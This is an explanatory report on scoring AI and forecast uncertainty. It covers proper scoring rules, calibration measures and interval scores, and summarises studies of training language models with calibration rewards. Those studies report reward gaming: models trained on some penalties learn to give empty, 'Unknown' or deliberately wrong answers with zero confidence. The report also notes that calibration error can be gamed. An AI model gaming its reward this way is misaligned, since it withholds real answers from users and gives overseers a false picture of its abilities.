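# Scoring AI uncertainty reported as samples, quantiles or explicit probabilities

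## In what forms can an AI system report its uncertainty?

An AI system can report its uncertainty by stating a probability, giving quantiles, or producing several possible outcomes whose spread shows how uncertain it is. These are all probabilistic forecasts, which assign probabilities to the possible outcomes instead of naming one of them. Neural networks make such forecasts of the weather, and language models, the programs behind chatbots, can attach a degree of confidence to an answer. Scoring measures how good a report was once the outcome is known, and the calculation depends on the report's form.

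Suppose a forecasting system represents tomorrow's highest temperature in some city by a bell curve centred on 28 degrees Celsius. An explicit probability is a number for how likely one event is, here a 25% chance that the temperature exceeds 30 degrees. A quantile is a value below which the outcome will fall with a given probability, called the quantile's level. The 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of this curve are 23, 28 and 33 degrees. A sample set is a collection of possible outcomes, such as ten temperatures drawn from the curve. Forecasters call the set an ensemble and each value a member.

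A factual question works the same way, except that the system is uncertain about the true answer instead of tomorrow's weather. Suppose a user asks a small language model what year the Suez Canal opened. The right answer is 1869, but the model sometimes answers 1859, the year digging began.

| Form of report | Tomorrow's temperature (°C) | Year the Suez Canal opened |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit probability | 25% for more than 30 | 1869, with 90% confidence |
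| Quantiles at 5%, 50%, 95% | 23, 28, 33 | 1859, 1869, 1869 |
| Sample set of ten | 27, 31, 25, 29, 28, 24, 33, 26, 29, 28 | 1869 seven times, 1859 three times |

The forms overlap, but they do not carry the same information. A 25% chance of exceeding 30 degrees is equivalent to a 75% quantile of 30 and leaves the rest of the distribution unspecified. A reader can infer from the three quantiles only that the chance of exceeding 30 lies between 5% and 50%. The sample set gives a coarse estimate of the probability of any event. Two of the ten members exceed 30, which gives 20%, but no set of ten equally weighted members can express 25%. Uncertainty about who designed the canal can be reported as a probability or a set of repeated answers, but not as quantiles, which require ordered outcomes.

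### Where each form comes from

A language model writes its text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw. The model therefore produces explicit probabilities before any answer appears, but these apply to tokens, whereas a user wants the probability of a claim. The answers "1869" and "It opened in 1869" mean the same thing but begin with different tokens, which is why the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) argues that uncertainty in language belongs to meanings rather than tokens. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning has also often settled on 1869 by the time the answer begins, so the token probability at that point measures little more than whether the model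 will copy its own conclusion.

Stated confidence is the probability a language model gives, in its reply, that its own answer is right. The model generates the "90%" in the example token by token, like the rest of the reply. Nothing forces this number to match the token probabilities or the answer frequency, which is the share of repeated answers that match a given one. In the example, the answer frequency for 1869 is 70%.

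Quantiles are more common in numerical forecasting, such as predicting electricity demand or sales. Engineers can give a network one output for each quantile level and train each output on the quantile score, which penalizes errors at different rates depending on whether the outcome is above or below the reported value. They can also fit a curve for the full distribution and calculate the quantiles from it.

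Sample sets come mainly from weather forecasting. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) describe the usual procedure in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. Forecasters make slightly altered versions of their best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, run a numerical weather model forward from each, and treat the results as a sample of the future weather. Each member of the set is a complete forecast of temperature, wind and rain, so the set also shows which values tend to occur together, which separate quantiles for each variable would not. Generative models, which use random numbers to produce text, images or forecasts, yield a sample set when run repeatedly with new random numbers. Many of these models are easy to sample from, even though the probability of a particular output is hard to compute.

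A sample set can be produced without randomness. In a study of wind speeds at the Stateline wind farm, on the border of Oregon and Washington, Gneiting and colleagues included a very simple method for forecasting two hours ahead. It takes the latest wind speed as its central guess and adds each of the 19 most recent errors of that guess to it separately, which gives the 19 speeds that make up the forecast. Over 5,136 forecasts, the central ranges meant to contain 90% of the outcomes contained 89.2% of them.

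### Independent runs and lists in one answer

People who work with language models use "sampling" for two procedures that can produce very different sets of answers. In the first, a user asks the model the same question in ten separate conversations and collects the answers. These are independent draws because no run has access to what another produced. In the second, the user asks once for ten possible answers and receives a list.

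When a model writes a list, each new item can depend on the ones before it. A list of ten temperatures may be in rising order or evenly spaced, and it may avoid repeats. A model asked for ten possible opening years for the canal will tend to list ten different ones, so 1869 appears once and gets a frequency of 10%, whatever probability the model would have given it. Ten separate runs can produce 1869 seven times, and that 70% frequency is an estimate of the model's probability for the year.

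A list that covers the plausible range evenly may serve some purposes better than ten random draws. But it is not a random sample, and counts of its members can't automatically be read as probabilities. A statement that an answer rests on "ten samples" is therefore incomplete without an explanation of how they were produced.

### What outside users can obtain in late 2026

A closed model is a model whose developer keeps the network private and lets others use it only through an app or a programming interface. Users can always ask in plain words for a stated confidence or a few quantiles, and they can repeat a question in fresh conversations as often as their budget allows. They may not have access to token probabilities or to the settings that control the random draw. The main setting is temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to come up. Another, top_p, excludes the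 least likely tokens.

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support log probabilities, the form in which developers release token probabilities, or custom values for temperature or top_p. The 17 November entry for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra mentions none of these features. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* says that programmers must remove all these parameters from their requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which is possible with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Outsiders may therefore be able to get token probabilities from some of the cheaper models when they answer without reasoning, but not from Astra. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traced the absence of log probabilities in reasoning models back to o1-preview,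 OpenAI's first reasoning model.

Anthropic restricts the random draw in much the same way. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells programmers to leave out temperature, top_p and top_k, and notes that the model's reasoning is always on. AWS's model card for an earlier version, *Claude Fable 5*, permits only a temperature of 1.0 or none, and a top_p of at least 0.99. Under such rules, an outsider can still collect independent draws but cannot widen or narrow their spread. This is partly convenient for anyone comparing answer frequencies, because two users of the same model at the same reasoning effort will be sampling under the same settings. None of these limits apply to models with public weights, and a user with enough hardware can read every token probability.

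### Scoring rules and honest reports

A scoring rule is a function that takes a reported distribution and the outcome and returns a number. For an event that either happens or does not, the best-known one is the Brier score:

(p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 25% for a day above 30 degrees scores 0.5625 if the day is that hot and 0.0625 if it is not. Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier as the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Brier's original version, which some publications still use, adds the squared differences for "hot" and "not hot", so its scores are twice as large.

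A short calculation shows why the square matters. Let q be the probability that the forecaster really believes, and p the one that the forecaster reports. By the forecaster's own lights, the event happens with probability q and costs (1 − p)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − q and costs p². The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the reported probability p. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals the system's belief q and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the lowest expected score. If the belief is 25%, the expected score is 0.1875 for a report of 25%, 0.21 for a report of 10%, and 0.25 for a report of either 0% or 50%.

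Some reasonable-looking rules don't reward honest reports. Suppose the score were the absolute difference between p and y instead of the squared difference. A forecaster who believes 25% would then expect a score of 0.375 from reporting 25% and a better score of 0.25 from reporting 0%. The best report would be 0% for any belief below 50% and 100% for any belief above it.

Waghmare and Ziegel give the general definition. Write Q for the distribution that the forecaster believes, P for the one reported, and S(P, Q) for the expected score of reporting P when outcomes follow Q. A scoring rule is proper if

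S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P is the same as Q. The Brier score is strictly proper. So is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which does a similar job for a whole distribution over one number.

The usual claim that proper scores reward honesty assumes a forecaster who has a belief, knows the scoring rule and tries to score well. A language model that nobody trained on the Brier score has no such incentive, and its stated confidence may be inaccurate without being dishonest. For such a model, the score only measures how good the reports were. It becomes an incentive when developers train a model on it.

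Here and in the rest of this report, a lower score is better. Some papers use the opposite convention, which differs only in sign. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define a proper rule as one under which forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting honestly, whereas their 2007 paper with Balabdaoui treats scores as penalties to minimize. Waghmare and Ziegel report that recent work mostly uses penalties.

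### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the 25% forecast scores 1.39 on a hot day and 0.29 on any other. The Brier score has a maximum of 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit, so the two differ on confident mistakes. If a forecaster puts an event at 1% and it happens, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score is 4.61. At 0.01%, the Brier score rises only to 0.9998, while the logarithmic score rises to 9.21. At zero, the logarithmic score is infinite.

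The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, so the report has to supply that probability. For a quantity such as temperature, this means a density, the height of the forecast curve at the observed value. If the temperature reaches 30.4 degrees, the bell curve has a density of about 0.096 there and the score is 2.34. The three quantiles do not determine a density. They put 45% of the probability between 28 and 33 degrees, and a reader who spreads it evenly over that range gets a density of 0.09 and a score of 2.41, but spreading it differently could change the score. The quantiles also do not specify the shape of the curve above 33 degrees. Taken literally, the ten-member sample set gives 30.4 degrees a probability of zero, which makes the score infinite. The members can be smoothed into a curve first, but the score then depends on the smoothing as well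 as on the forecast.

### Calibration and sharpness

A single score mixes two qualities that are worth separating. One is calibration, which *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines as events with a declared probability p occurring a fraction p of the time. For quantiles, about 5% of outcomes should fall below the 5% quantile. For a set of ten samples, the outcome should land equally often in each of the eleven intervals below, between and above the sorted samples. Checking calibration requires many forecasts, since one hot day is compatible with both a 25% and a 75% chance of heat.

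Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, and it can be read from the forecasts alone. A range of 27 to 29 degrees is sharper than one of 23 to 33, which does not make it right. Gneiting and colleagues recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated, and they show with a simulation why calibration is not enough. In each of 10,000 rounds the computer draws a number μ at random, which stands for the current state of the atmosphere, and then draws the outcome from a bell curve centred on μ. Four imaginary forecasters report a distribution each time:

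- The ideal forecaster sees μ and reports the correct curve.
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always reports the same wide curve, the long-run spread of outcomes.
- The unfocused forecaster blends the correct curve with one shifted to the left or right.
- Hamill's forecaster, named after the meteorologist who devised the example, reports a curve that is too high, too low or too wide, picking one of these errors at random each time.

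| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% range | Average width of that range | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 |

The four forecasters are nearly indistinguishable in the share of outcomes that fall inside their ranges. Hamill's forecaster comes within half a point of the target even though all 10,000 of its forecasts are wrong, because the errors cancel over the long run. The forecasters do differ in the width of their ranges and in their logarithmic scores, and the ideal forecaster ranks first on both.

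A language model that answers 60% of a set of questions correctly and states 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust. Its average Brier score is 0.24. Another model is also right 60% of the time, but it states 90% confidence on half the questions and 30% on the other half, and is right at those rates. It is equally well calibrated but sharper, and its average Brier score is 0.15.

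Under any proper score, the true distribution does best on average. But Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose an event happens 10% of the time, and one model always states 1% while another always states 20%. The model that states 1% has a slightly better average Brier score (0.098 against 0.100, where lower is better). The model that states 20% has a better average logarithmic score (0.36 against 0.47, where lower is again better), because the logarithmic score heavily penalises the other model's rare but confident misses. Which model is the better forecaster depends on how much harm such a miss would do to the person using the forecast.

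## What do explicit probabilities and quantiles reward?

Under a proper score, forecasters who can't influence the event, such as weather forecasters, do best on average by reporting honestly. A language model that states its confidence in its own answer also chooses that answer, so it can make "this answer is right" false by giving a wrong answer. A reward for stated confidence has to account for this.

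### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence together

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning. The model answers many questions, a program gives each response a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. Lower values are better for scores such as the Brier score, so the reward includes them with a minus sign.

The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It ignores stated confidence, so it doesn't penalize a model for being overconfident. In an experiment in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training with this kind of reward raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

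Rewarding only the Brier score creates a worse problem, because a model can avoid any penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. Suppose a model's best guess at the year the Suez Canal opened has a 30% chance of being right. If the model gives that guess with 30% confidence, its expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If it answers "3024" with 0% confidence, its penalty is zero.

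In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried this reward on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had already trained to answer correctly. It got 63% of the questions right on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two paragraphs. After further training on the Brier penalty alone, the model gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy was 0% and its Brier score was a perfect zero. When they used the penalty to train only the part of the response that analyses and states the confidence, accuracy was 62%.

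Their main proposal is to add the two rewards together:

c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. The first term does not depend on q, so the best confidence to state is still p, the true chance that the answer is right. With that confidence, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

The expected reward rises with p, the probability that the answer is right, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer. An answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.09, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0.

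The logarithmic score is also proper, but subtracting logarithmic loss from correctness can give a deliberately wrong answer a higher score than an honest attempt. An honest attempt with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is about −0.31 when p is 30%. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0% scores 0.

| Chance of being right | Brier penalty alone | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus logarithmic loss |
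|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0%, on purpose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for when the combination works. Let λ be the bonus for a right answer, S(p, 1) the penalty for stating p and being right, and S(p, 0) the penalty for stating p and being wrong. Now suppose the model finds a slightly better answer, whose chance of being right is higher by a small amount d. The expected bonus rises by λd. The expected penalty changes by d × (S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)), because a fraction d of the cases move from wrong to right. The model will also raise its stated confidence to match, but a tiny adjustment makes no further difference, because p was already the best number to state. Better answers therefore never lower the reward as long as

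S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

For the Brier score, the left side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. A model that is right after stating very low confidence gets a very large penalty, which no fixed bonus can always offset.

### What happened in training

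Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions kept both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, a third kept one, and a third kept neither. The researchers tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets, and measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they sorted the answers into ten bins by stated confidence, took the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

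| Reward in training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness minus logarithmic loss | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty removed most of the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. In a separate run on mathematics problems, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7% with the penalty and 72.9% without it. The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar kinds of questions, where the error was still large at 0.21.

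The logarithmic version did not collapse on HotpotQA, despite the incentive, but it did in a toy task that Damani and colleagues designed to be hard to predict. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and could either name the next draw or answer −1 with 0% confidence. The model trained with the Brier penalty named the right option 34.4% of the time, while the model trained with the logarithmic penalty answered −1 almost every time.

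In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) later found the exploit on ordinary questions. They trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on HotpotQA questions with two of the source paragraphs removed at random. They also tried doubling the Brier penalty, which breaks the condition above. An honest attempt then has a negative expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. With the logarithmic penalty, the expected reward is negative below about 65%.

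| Reward in training | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, where giving up gains the most reward. Some responses late in training were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath-103K, a set of hard maths problems, both flawed rewards drove accuracy to almost zero. On the BigMath problems the logarithmic penalty lowered accuracy by only a few points, so a flawed reward doesn't always make a model give up, and Tan and colleagues don't settle when it does. Dividing the logarithmic penalty by about 5.3 prevented the problem in their experiments, because the bonus then outweighs the penalty for every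 confidence above roughly 0.5%.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to a kind of quiz proposed by Adam Kalai and colleagues. Each quiz has a stated threshold t. A right answer scores 1 point, no answer scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so it is worth answering only if the chance of being right is above 75%. A stated confidence of 80% can be read as a decision to answer every quiz with a threshold below 80% and skip the rest. Averaging the points over all thresholds, with weight 2(1 − t) on each, gives exactly the reward of correctness minus Brier. Developers most worried about confident errors can put more weight on high thresholds. In most of Tan and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way were less prone to overconfidence.

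Other groups have tested the Brier version with mixed results. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used an algebraically identical reward on Llama-3-8B in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. Average stated confidence fell from 0.87 to 0.40 and ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. These changes are relative to the model before training, so they don't show how the penalty affects accuracy compared with training for correctness alone. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) compares the two training methods on HotpotQA with three base models. Training for correctness alone raised accuracy by 32.1% of its starting value, and correctness minus Brier raised it by 20.8%.

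This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the best possible behaviour and not how quickly training finds it. One possible reason for the gap is that p² is nearly flat for small p. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected reward under correctness alone but only 0.03 under correctness minus Brier, so the model gets a weaker signal on the questions it finds hardest.

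### Gaming the calibration error

The ECE is the most common summary of calibration in these experiments, but it is not a proper score. A forecaster can often improve its ECE by always stating the base rate, which is how often the event happens overall.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can favor a forecaster who always says 50% over one who reports the true probabilities. Suppose there are 1,000 events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The forecaster who reports those probabilities has about 100 forecasts in each of ten bins. By chance alone, the share of events that happen in a bin will differ from the average forecast by a few percentage points, so the ECE is about 0.03. The forecaster who always says 50% has all 1,000 forecasts in one bin, where chance has less effect, and gets an ECE of about 0.01. The Brier score ranks them correctly, at 0.17 for the forecaster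 who reports the true probabilities and 0.25 for the other.

Without bins the distortion is larger. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) give an example in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* with true probabilities between one third and two thirds. If only identical forecasts are grouped, each honest forecast is alone in its group, where the event happened either 0% or 100% of the time. The calibration error of honest forecasts is therefore at least 0.33 however many there are, while the error from always stating 50% shrinks towards zero as forecasts accumulate. They also prove that, for the calibration measures in common use, replacing a set of forecasts with their average never makes measured calibration worse, whatever the outcomes.

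The number of bins matters too, because more bins mean fewer forecasts in each and more noise. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared versions of an image classifier and found that the relationship between calibration error and predictive quality reversed when they used 2,000 bins instead of 5.

In Damani and colleagues' results, one model was well calibrated on one test by coincidence. The model, which was trained only for correctness, gave 85% to 100% confidence on everything. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it was right 90.8% of the time, so its ECE was 0.09, against 0.30 for the model trained with the Brier penalty. Even the Brier score favoured it there, 0.09 to 0.17, because the other model's confidence was much too low. But its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA,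 a test of obscure facts, its confidence was in the same range but its accuracy was 12.4%, so its ECE was 0.88. A good score on one set of questions that a model mostly gets right is weak evidence that its confidence is a good guide to which answers are right.

Forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast can also improve their calibration by reporting probabilities they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster has said 50% a hundred times and the event has happened 54 times. If the forecaster then says 50% for eight events that are certain not to happen, the record becomes 54 out of 108, which is perfect calibration. Under the Brier score, each of those eight forecasts would receive a penalty of 0.25, while a forecast of 0% would receive none.

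Hartline and colleagues designed a calibration measure that removes the incentive to lump forecasts together when all the forecasts are made before any outcome is known. It splits the forecasts into two groups at a randomly chosen probability, adds up the differences between forecast and outcome in each group, and squares each total. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages over all possible splits. The expected result is the sum of two terms. The first measures systematic error and is zero for honest forecasts. The second is noise, which equals the sum of p(1 − p) over all the events divided by the square of the number of forecasts, where p is each event's true probability. The noise doesn't depend on what the forecaster reports, so lumping forecasts together no longer helps. A constant forecast at the base rate still does well because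 it is calibrated. For forecasts made one after another, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no measure can both detect miscalibration reliably and make honesty exactly optimal.

### The quantile score

Let τ be the level of a quantile, q the value reported for it and y the outcome. The quantile score is

τ(y − q) if y is at or above q,

(1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q.

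Suppose a forecaster reports 33 degrees as the 95% quantile of tomorrow's highest temperature. If the temperature turns out to be 30, the score is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. If it is 36, the score is 0.95 × 3 = 2.85. The penalty for an outcome above the quantile is 19 times the penalty for one equally far below it, which discourages the forecaster from setting the quantile too low.

To see why the true quantile is the best report, consider raising q by a small amount d. Let F(q) be the probability that the outcome falls below q. With probability F(q) the outcome is below, and the change costs (1 − τ)d. With probability 1 − F(q) it is above, and the change saves τd. The expected score therefore changes by

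(1 − τ)d × F(q) − τd × (1 − F(q)) = d × (F(q) − τ).

Raising the report reduces the expected score when F(q) is less than τ, and lowering the report reduces it when F(q) is greater than τ. The expected score is therefore lowest where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the quantile. In the temperature example, a report of 30 degrees has a 75% chance of being above the outcome, so raising it improves the expected score until the report reaches 33.

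A forecaster who reports several quantiles receives a separate score for each, and the total is best when every quantile is right. For the 95% quantile, the best report is the value that the forecaster believes the outcome has a 5% chance of exceeding, regardless of how far above it the outcome could fall.

### Interval scores in epidemic forecasting

Epidemic forecasters usually report quantiles in pairs, such as the 5% and 95% quantiles that bound a central 90% interval. The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval, but it is as easy to game as calibration error. A forecaster can reach 90% coverage by giving an extremely wide interval nine times out of ten and an extremely narrow one the tenth time.

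The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval).

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 20 times as much to the score as a unit of width. The interval score is the sum of the quantile scores for the two ends, multiplied by 2/α, so it is best when both ends are the true quantiles.

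The weighted interval score combines K intervals with the median m:

(½|y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × each interval score) / (K + ½).

With these weights, the result is twice the average quantile score over the reported levels. It approaches the CRPS as the levels increase in number and evenly cover the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose two teams forecast next week's hospital admissions in a city. Both give a median of 100. The first gives a 50% interval of 80 to 130 and a 90% interval of 50 to 200. The second gives wider intervals of 70 to 160 and 40 to 280. If there are 220 admissions, the first team's 50% interval has a score of 50 + 4 × 90 = 410 and its 90% interval a score of 150 + 20 × 20 = 550. Its weighted interval score is

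(½ × 120 + 0.25 × 410 + 0.05 × 550) / 2.5 = 76.

| Forecast | Outcome | Part due to width | Part due to forecasting too low | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 120 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Wide | 120 | 13.8 | 4 | 17.8 |
| Narrow | 220 | 8 | 68 | 76 |
| Wide | 220 | 13.8 | 48 | 61.8 |

The narrow forecast scores better if admissions stay near the median, and the wide one scores better if they surge. If 120 and 220 were the only possible outcomes, the wide forecast would have the better expected score once the chance of 220 exceeded 29%. The score is popular partly because it has separate parts for width, forecasting too low and forecasting too high, so a team can see what kind of error it is making.

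*EpiFlow* (2026), a system for forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the weighted interval score the de facto standard in its field. It uses 11 intervals, which together with a median make 23 quantiles. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* describes the score as strictly proper. This holds only for the reported quantiles, because any two distributions that share those quantiles receive the same score.

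The score is in the units of the forecast, so places with large numbers dominate an average. A median of 100 when the outcome is 200 is penalized as much as a median of 10,000 when the outcome is 10,100, although the first outcome was twice the forecast. Scoring the logarithms instead makes the first penalty about 70 times as large as the second. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) found that such a change altered the ranking of models. It put more weight on missing the start of an upswing and less on missing the downturn after a peak. The honest report is the same on either scale, because the logarithm of the 95% quantile is the 95% quantile of the logarithm.

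### What quantiles leave out

Quantiles contain no information about what happens beyond the outermost level. Take the first team's 95% quantile of 200 admissions and consider two beliefs that are both consistent with it:

- The remaining 5% of the probability is spread between 200 and 250 admissions.
- Of the remaining 5%, 4% is spread between 200 and 250, and 1% is on an outbreak with 2,000 admissions.

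If the two beliefs agree below 200, all their reported quantiles are identical, and so are their scores for any outcome. But the chance of more than 1,000 admissions is zero under the first belief and 1% under the second, and a hospital deciding whether to prepare for a disaster needs to know that chance. If a 99% quantile is added, the scores still don't depend on how each belief distributes the 1% above it. In weekly forecasts, that 1% is about one week every two years.

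Quantiles also don't show the shape of the distribution between the reported levels. Suppose a new outbreak will either die out with 20 admissions or spread and cause 400, with equal probability. Every number from 20 to 400 is then a median, because half of the probability lies on either side, and they all have the same expected quantile score. A team could report 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of 20, 210 and 400, and a reader would probably imagine a distribution that peaks at 210, an outcome that cannot happen.

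Quantiles for separate quantities also don't show how the quantities vary together. Suppose admissions at each of two hospitals follow a bell curve centred on 100, with a 95% quantile of 200. If the two always rise and fall together, the 95% quantile of their total is 400. If they are independent, it is about 341, because the two hospitals are unlikely to have very high admissions in the same week. The same problem arises with a single hospital over several weeks, because weekly quantiles do not determine the chance that beds run out during the month or the likely height of the peak.

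### Forecast hubs and time-series models

A forecast hub collects predictions of the same quantities from many research teams in a common format. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that forecasts in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub came as central intervals "for practical reasons". Earlier disease-forecasting challenges had used the logarithmic score, but it needs a full distribution, so the hub's forecasts could not be scored that way. A short list of quantiles suits a hub because the files are small and teams can produce the list from a formula, thousands of simulations or human judgement.

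Some hubs now ask for samples when the relationship between quantities matters. The US scenario modeling hubs, which collect projections under stated assumptions about things like vaccination, take simulated trajectories covering many weeks. The US hub for estimating the shares of coronavirus variants takes sampled sets of shares. Each set adds up to 100%, which separate quantiles for each variant generally would not.

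Many developers of time-series foundation models have switched from samples to quantiles. These models are networks trained on large collections of unrelated series, such as sales, traffic and electricity use, so that users can apply them to new series without further training. Amazon's Chronos, released in 2024, generated possible futures one step at a time, much as a language model generates text. Its successors Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 output quantiles directly. Users also drew samples from the first version of Salesforce's Moirai model, whereas Moirai 2.0 outputs quantiles.

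The main advantage of predicting quantiles is speed. Drawing 20 possible futures of 64 steps each takes 1,280 generation steps, whereas a network with an output for every quantile and time step can produce the whole forecast at once. Developers can also train these outputs directly on the quantile score, which common benchmarks for such models use in some form. However, separate quantiles for each time step don't show how the steps move together. A shop that has quantiles of demand for each of the next seven days can decide how much to stock for any one day, but it can't work out the 95% quantile of total demand for the week without an assumption about how the days are related.

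## How can a set of samples be scored against a single outcome?

A sample set keeps information that separate quantiles lose, but how to score it is less obvious. Each forecast has only one outcome, and most members of even a very good set will differ from it. The usual approach is to give each member equal weight and compare the resulting distribution with the outcome, which gives a plug-in score. One can also treat the members as a random sample from an underlying distribution, which requires a correction when the set is small.

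### Building the CRPS from the Brier score

Suppose a forecaster reports three members, 2, 4 and 9, and the outcome is 5. For any threshold, the set implies a probability that the outcome will be at or below it, namely the share of members at or below it. At a threshold of 3 that probability is one third. The outcome was above 3, so the Brier score for this event is (1/3 − 0)² = 0.11. The CRPS adds up such Brier scores over every possible threshold x:

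CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast's cumulative distribution, the probability it gives to values of x or less. The term 1{y ≤ x} is 0 when the threshold x is below the outcome y and 1 otherwise.

| Thresholds | F(x) | Outcome's step | Squared gap | Length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 4 to 5 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 | 1 | 0.44 |
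| 5 to 9 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 4 | 0.44 |
| Above 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | any | 0 |

The total is 10/9, or about 1.11. An honest report has the best expected Brier score at every threshold, so it also has the best expected total. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the CRPS is the most popular score in meteorology for outcomes that are single numbers. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome and equals the absolute error when all the members are identical, so the score can compare a sample set with a single-number forecast on the same scale.

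Someone who cares mostly about high values can give more weight to high thresholds. Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, list weights that emphasize the centre, one tail or both tails. If only thresholds above 6 count, the score in the example is 3 × 1/9 = 0.33. The honest report is still optimal, but the score no longer depends on how the forecast divides its probability below 6.

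### The same score from distances

The CRPS has an equivalent form that needs no thresholds:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

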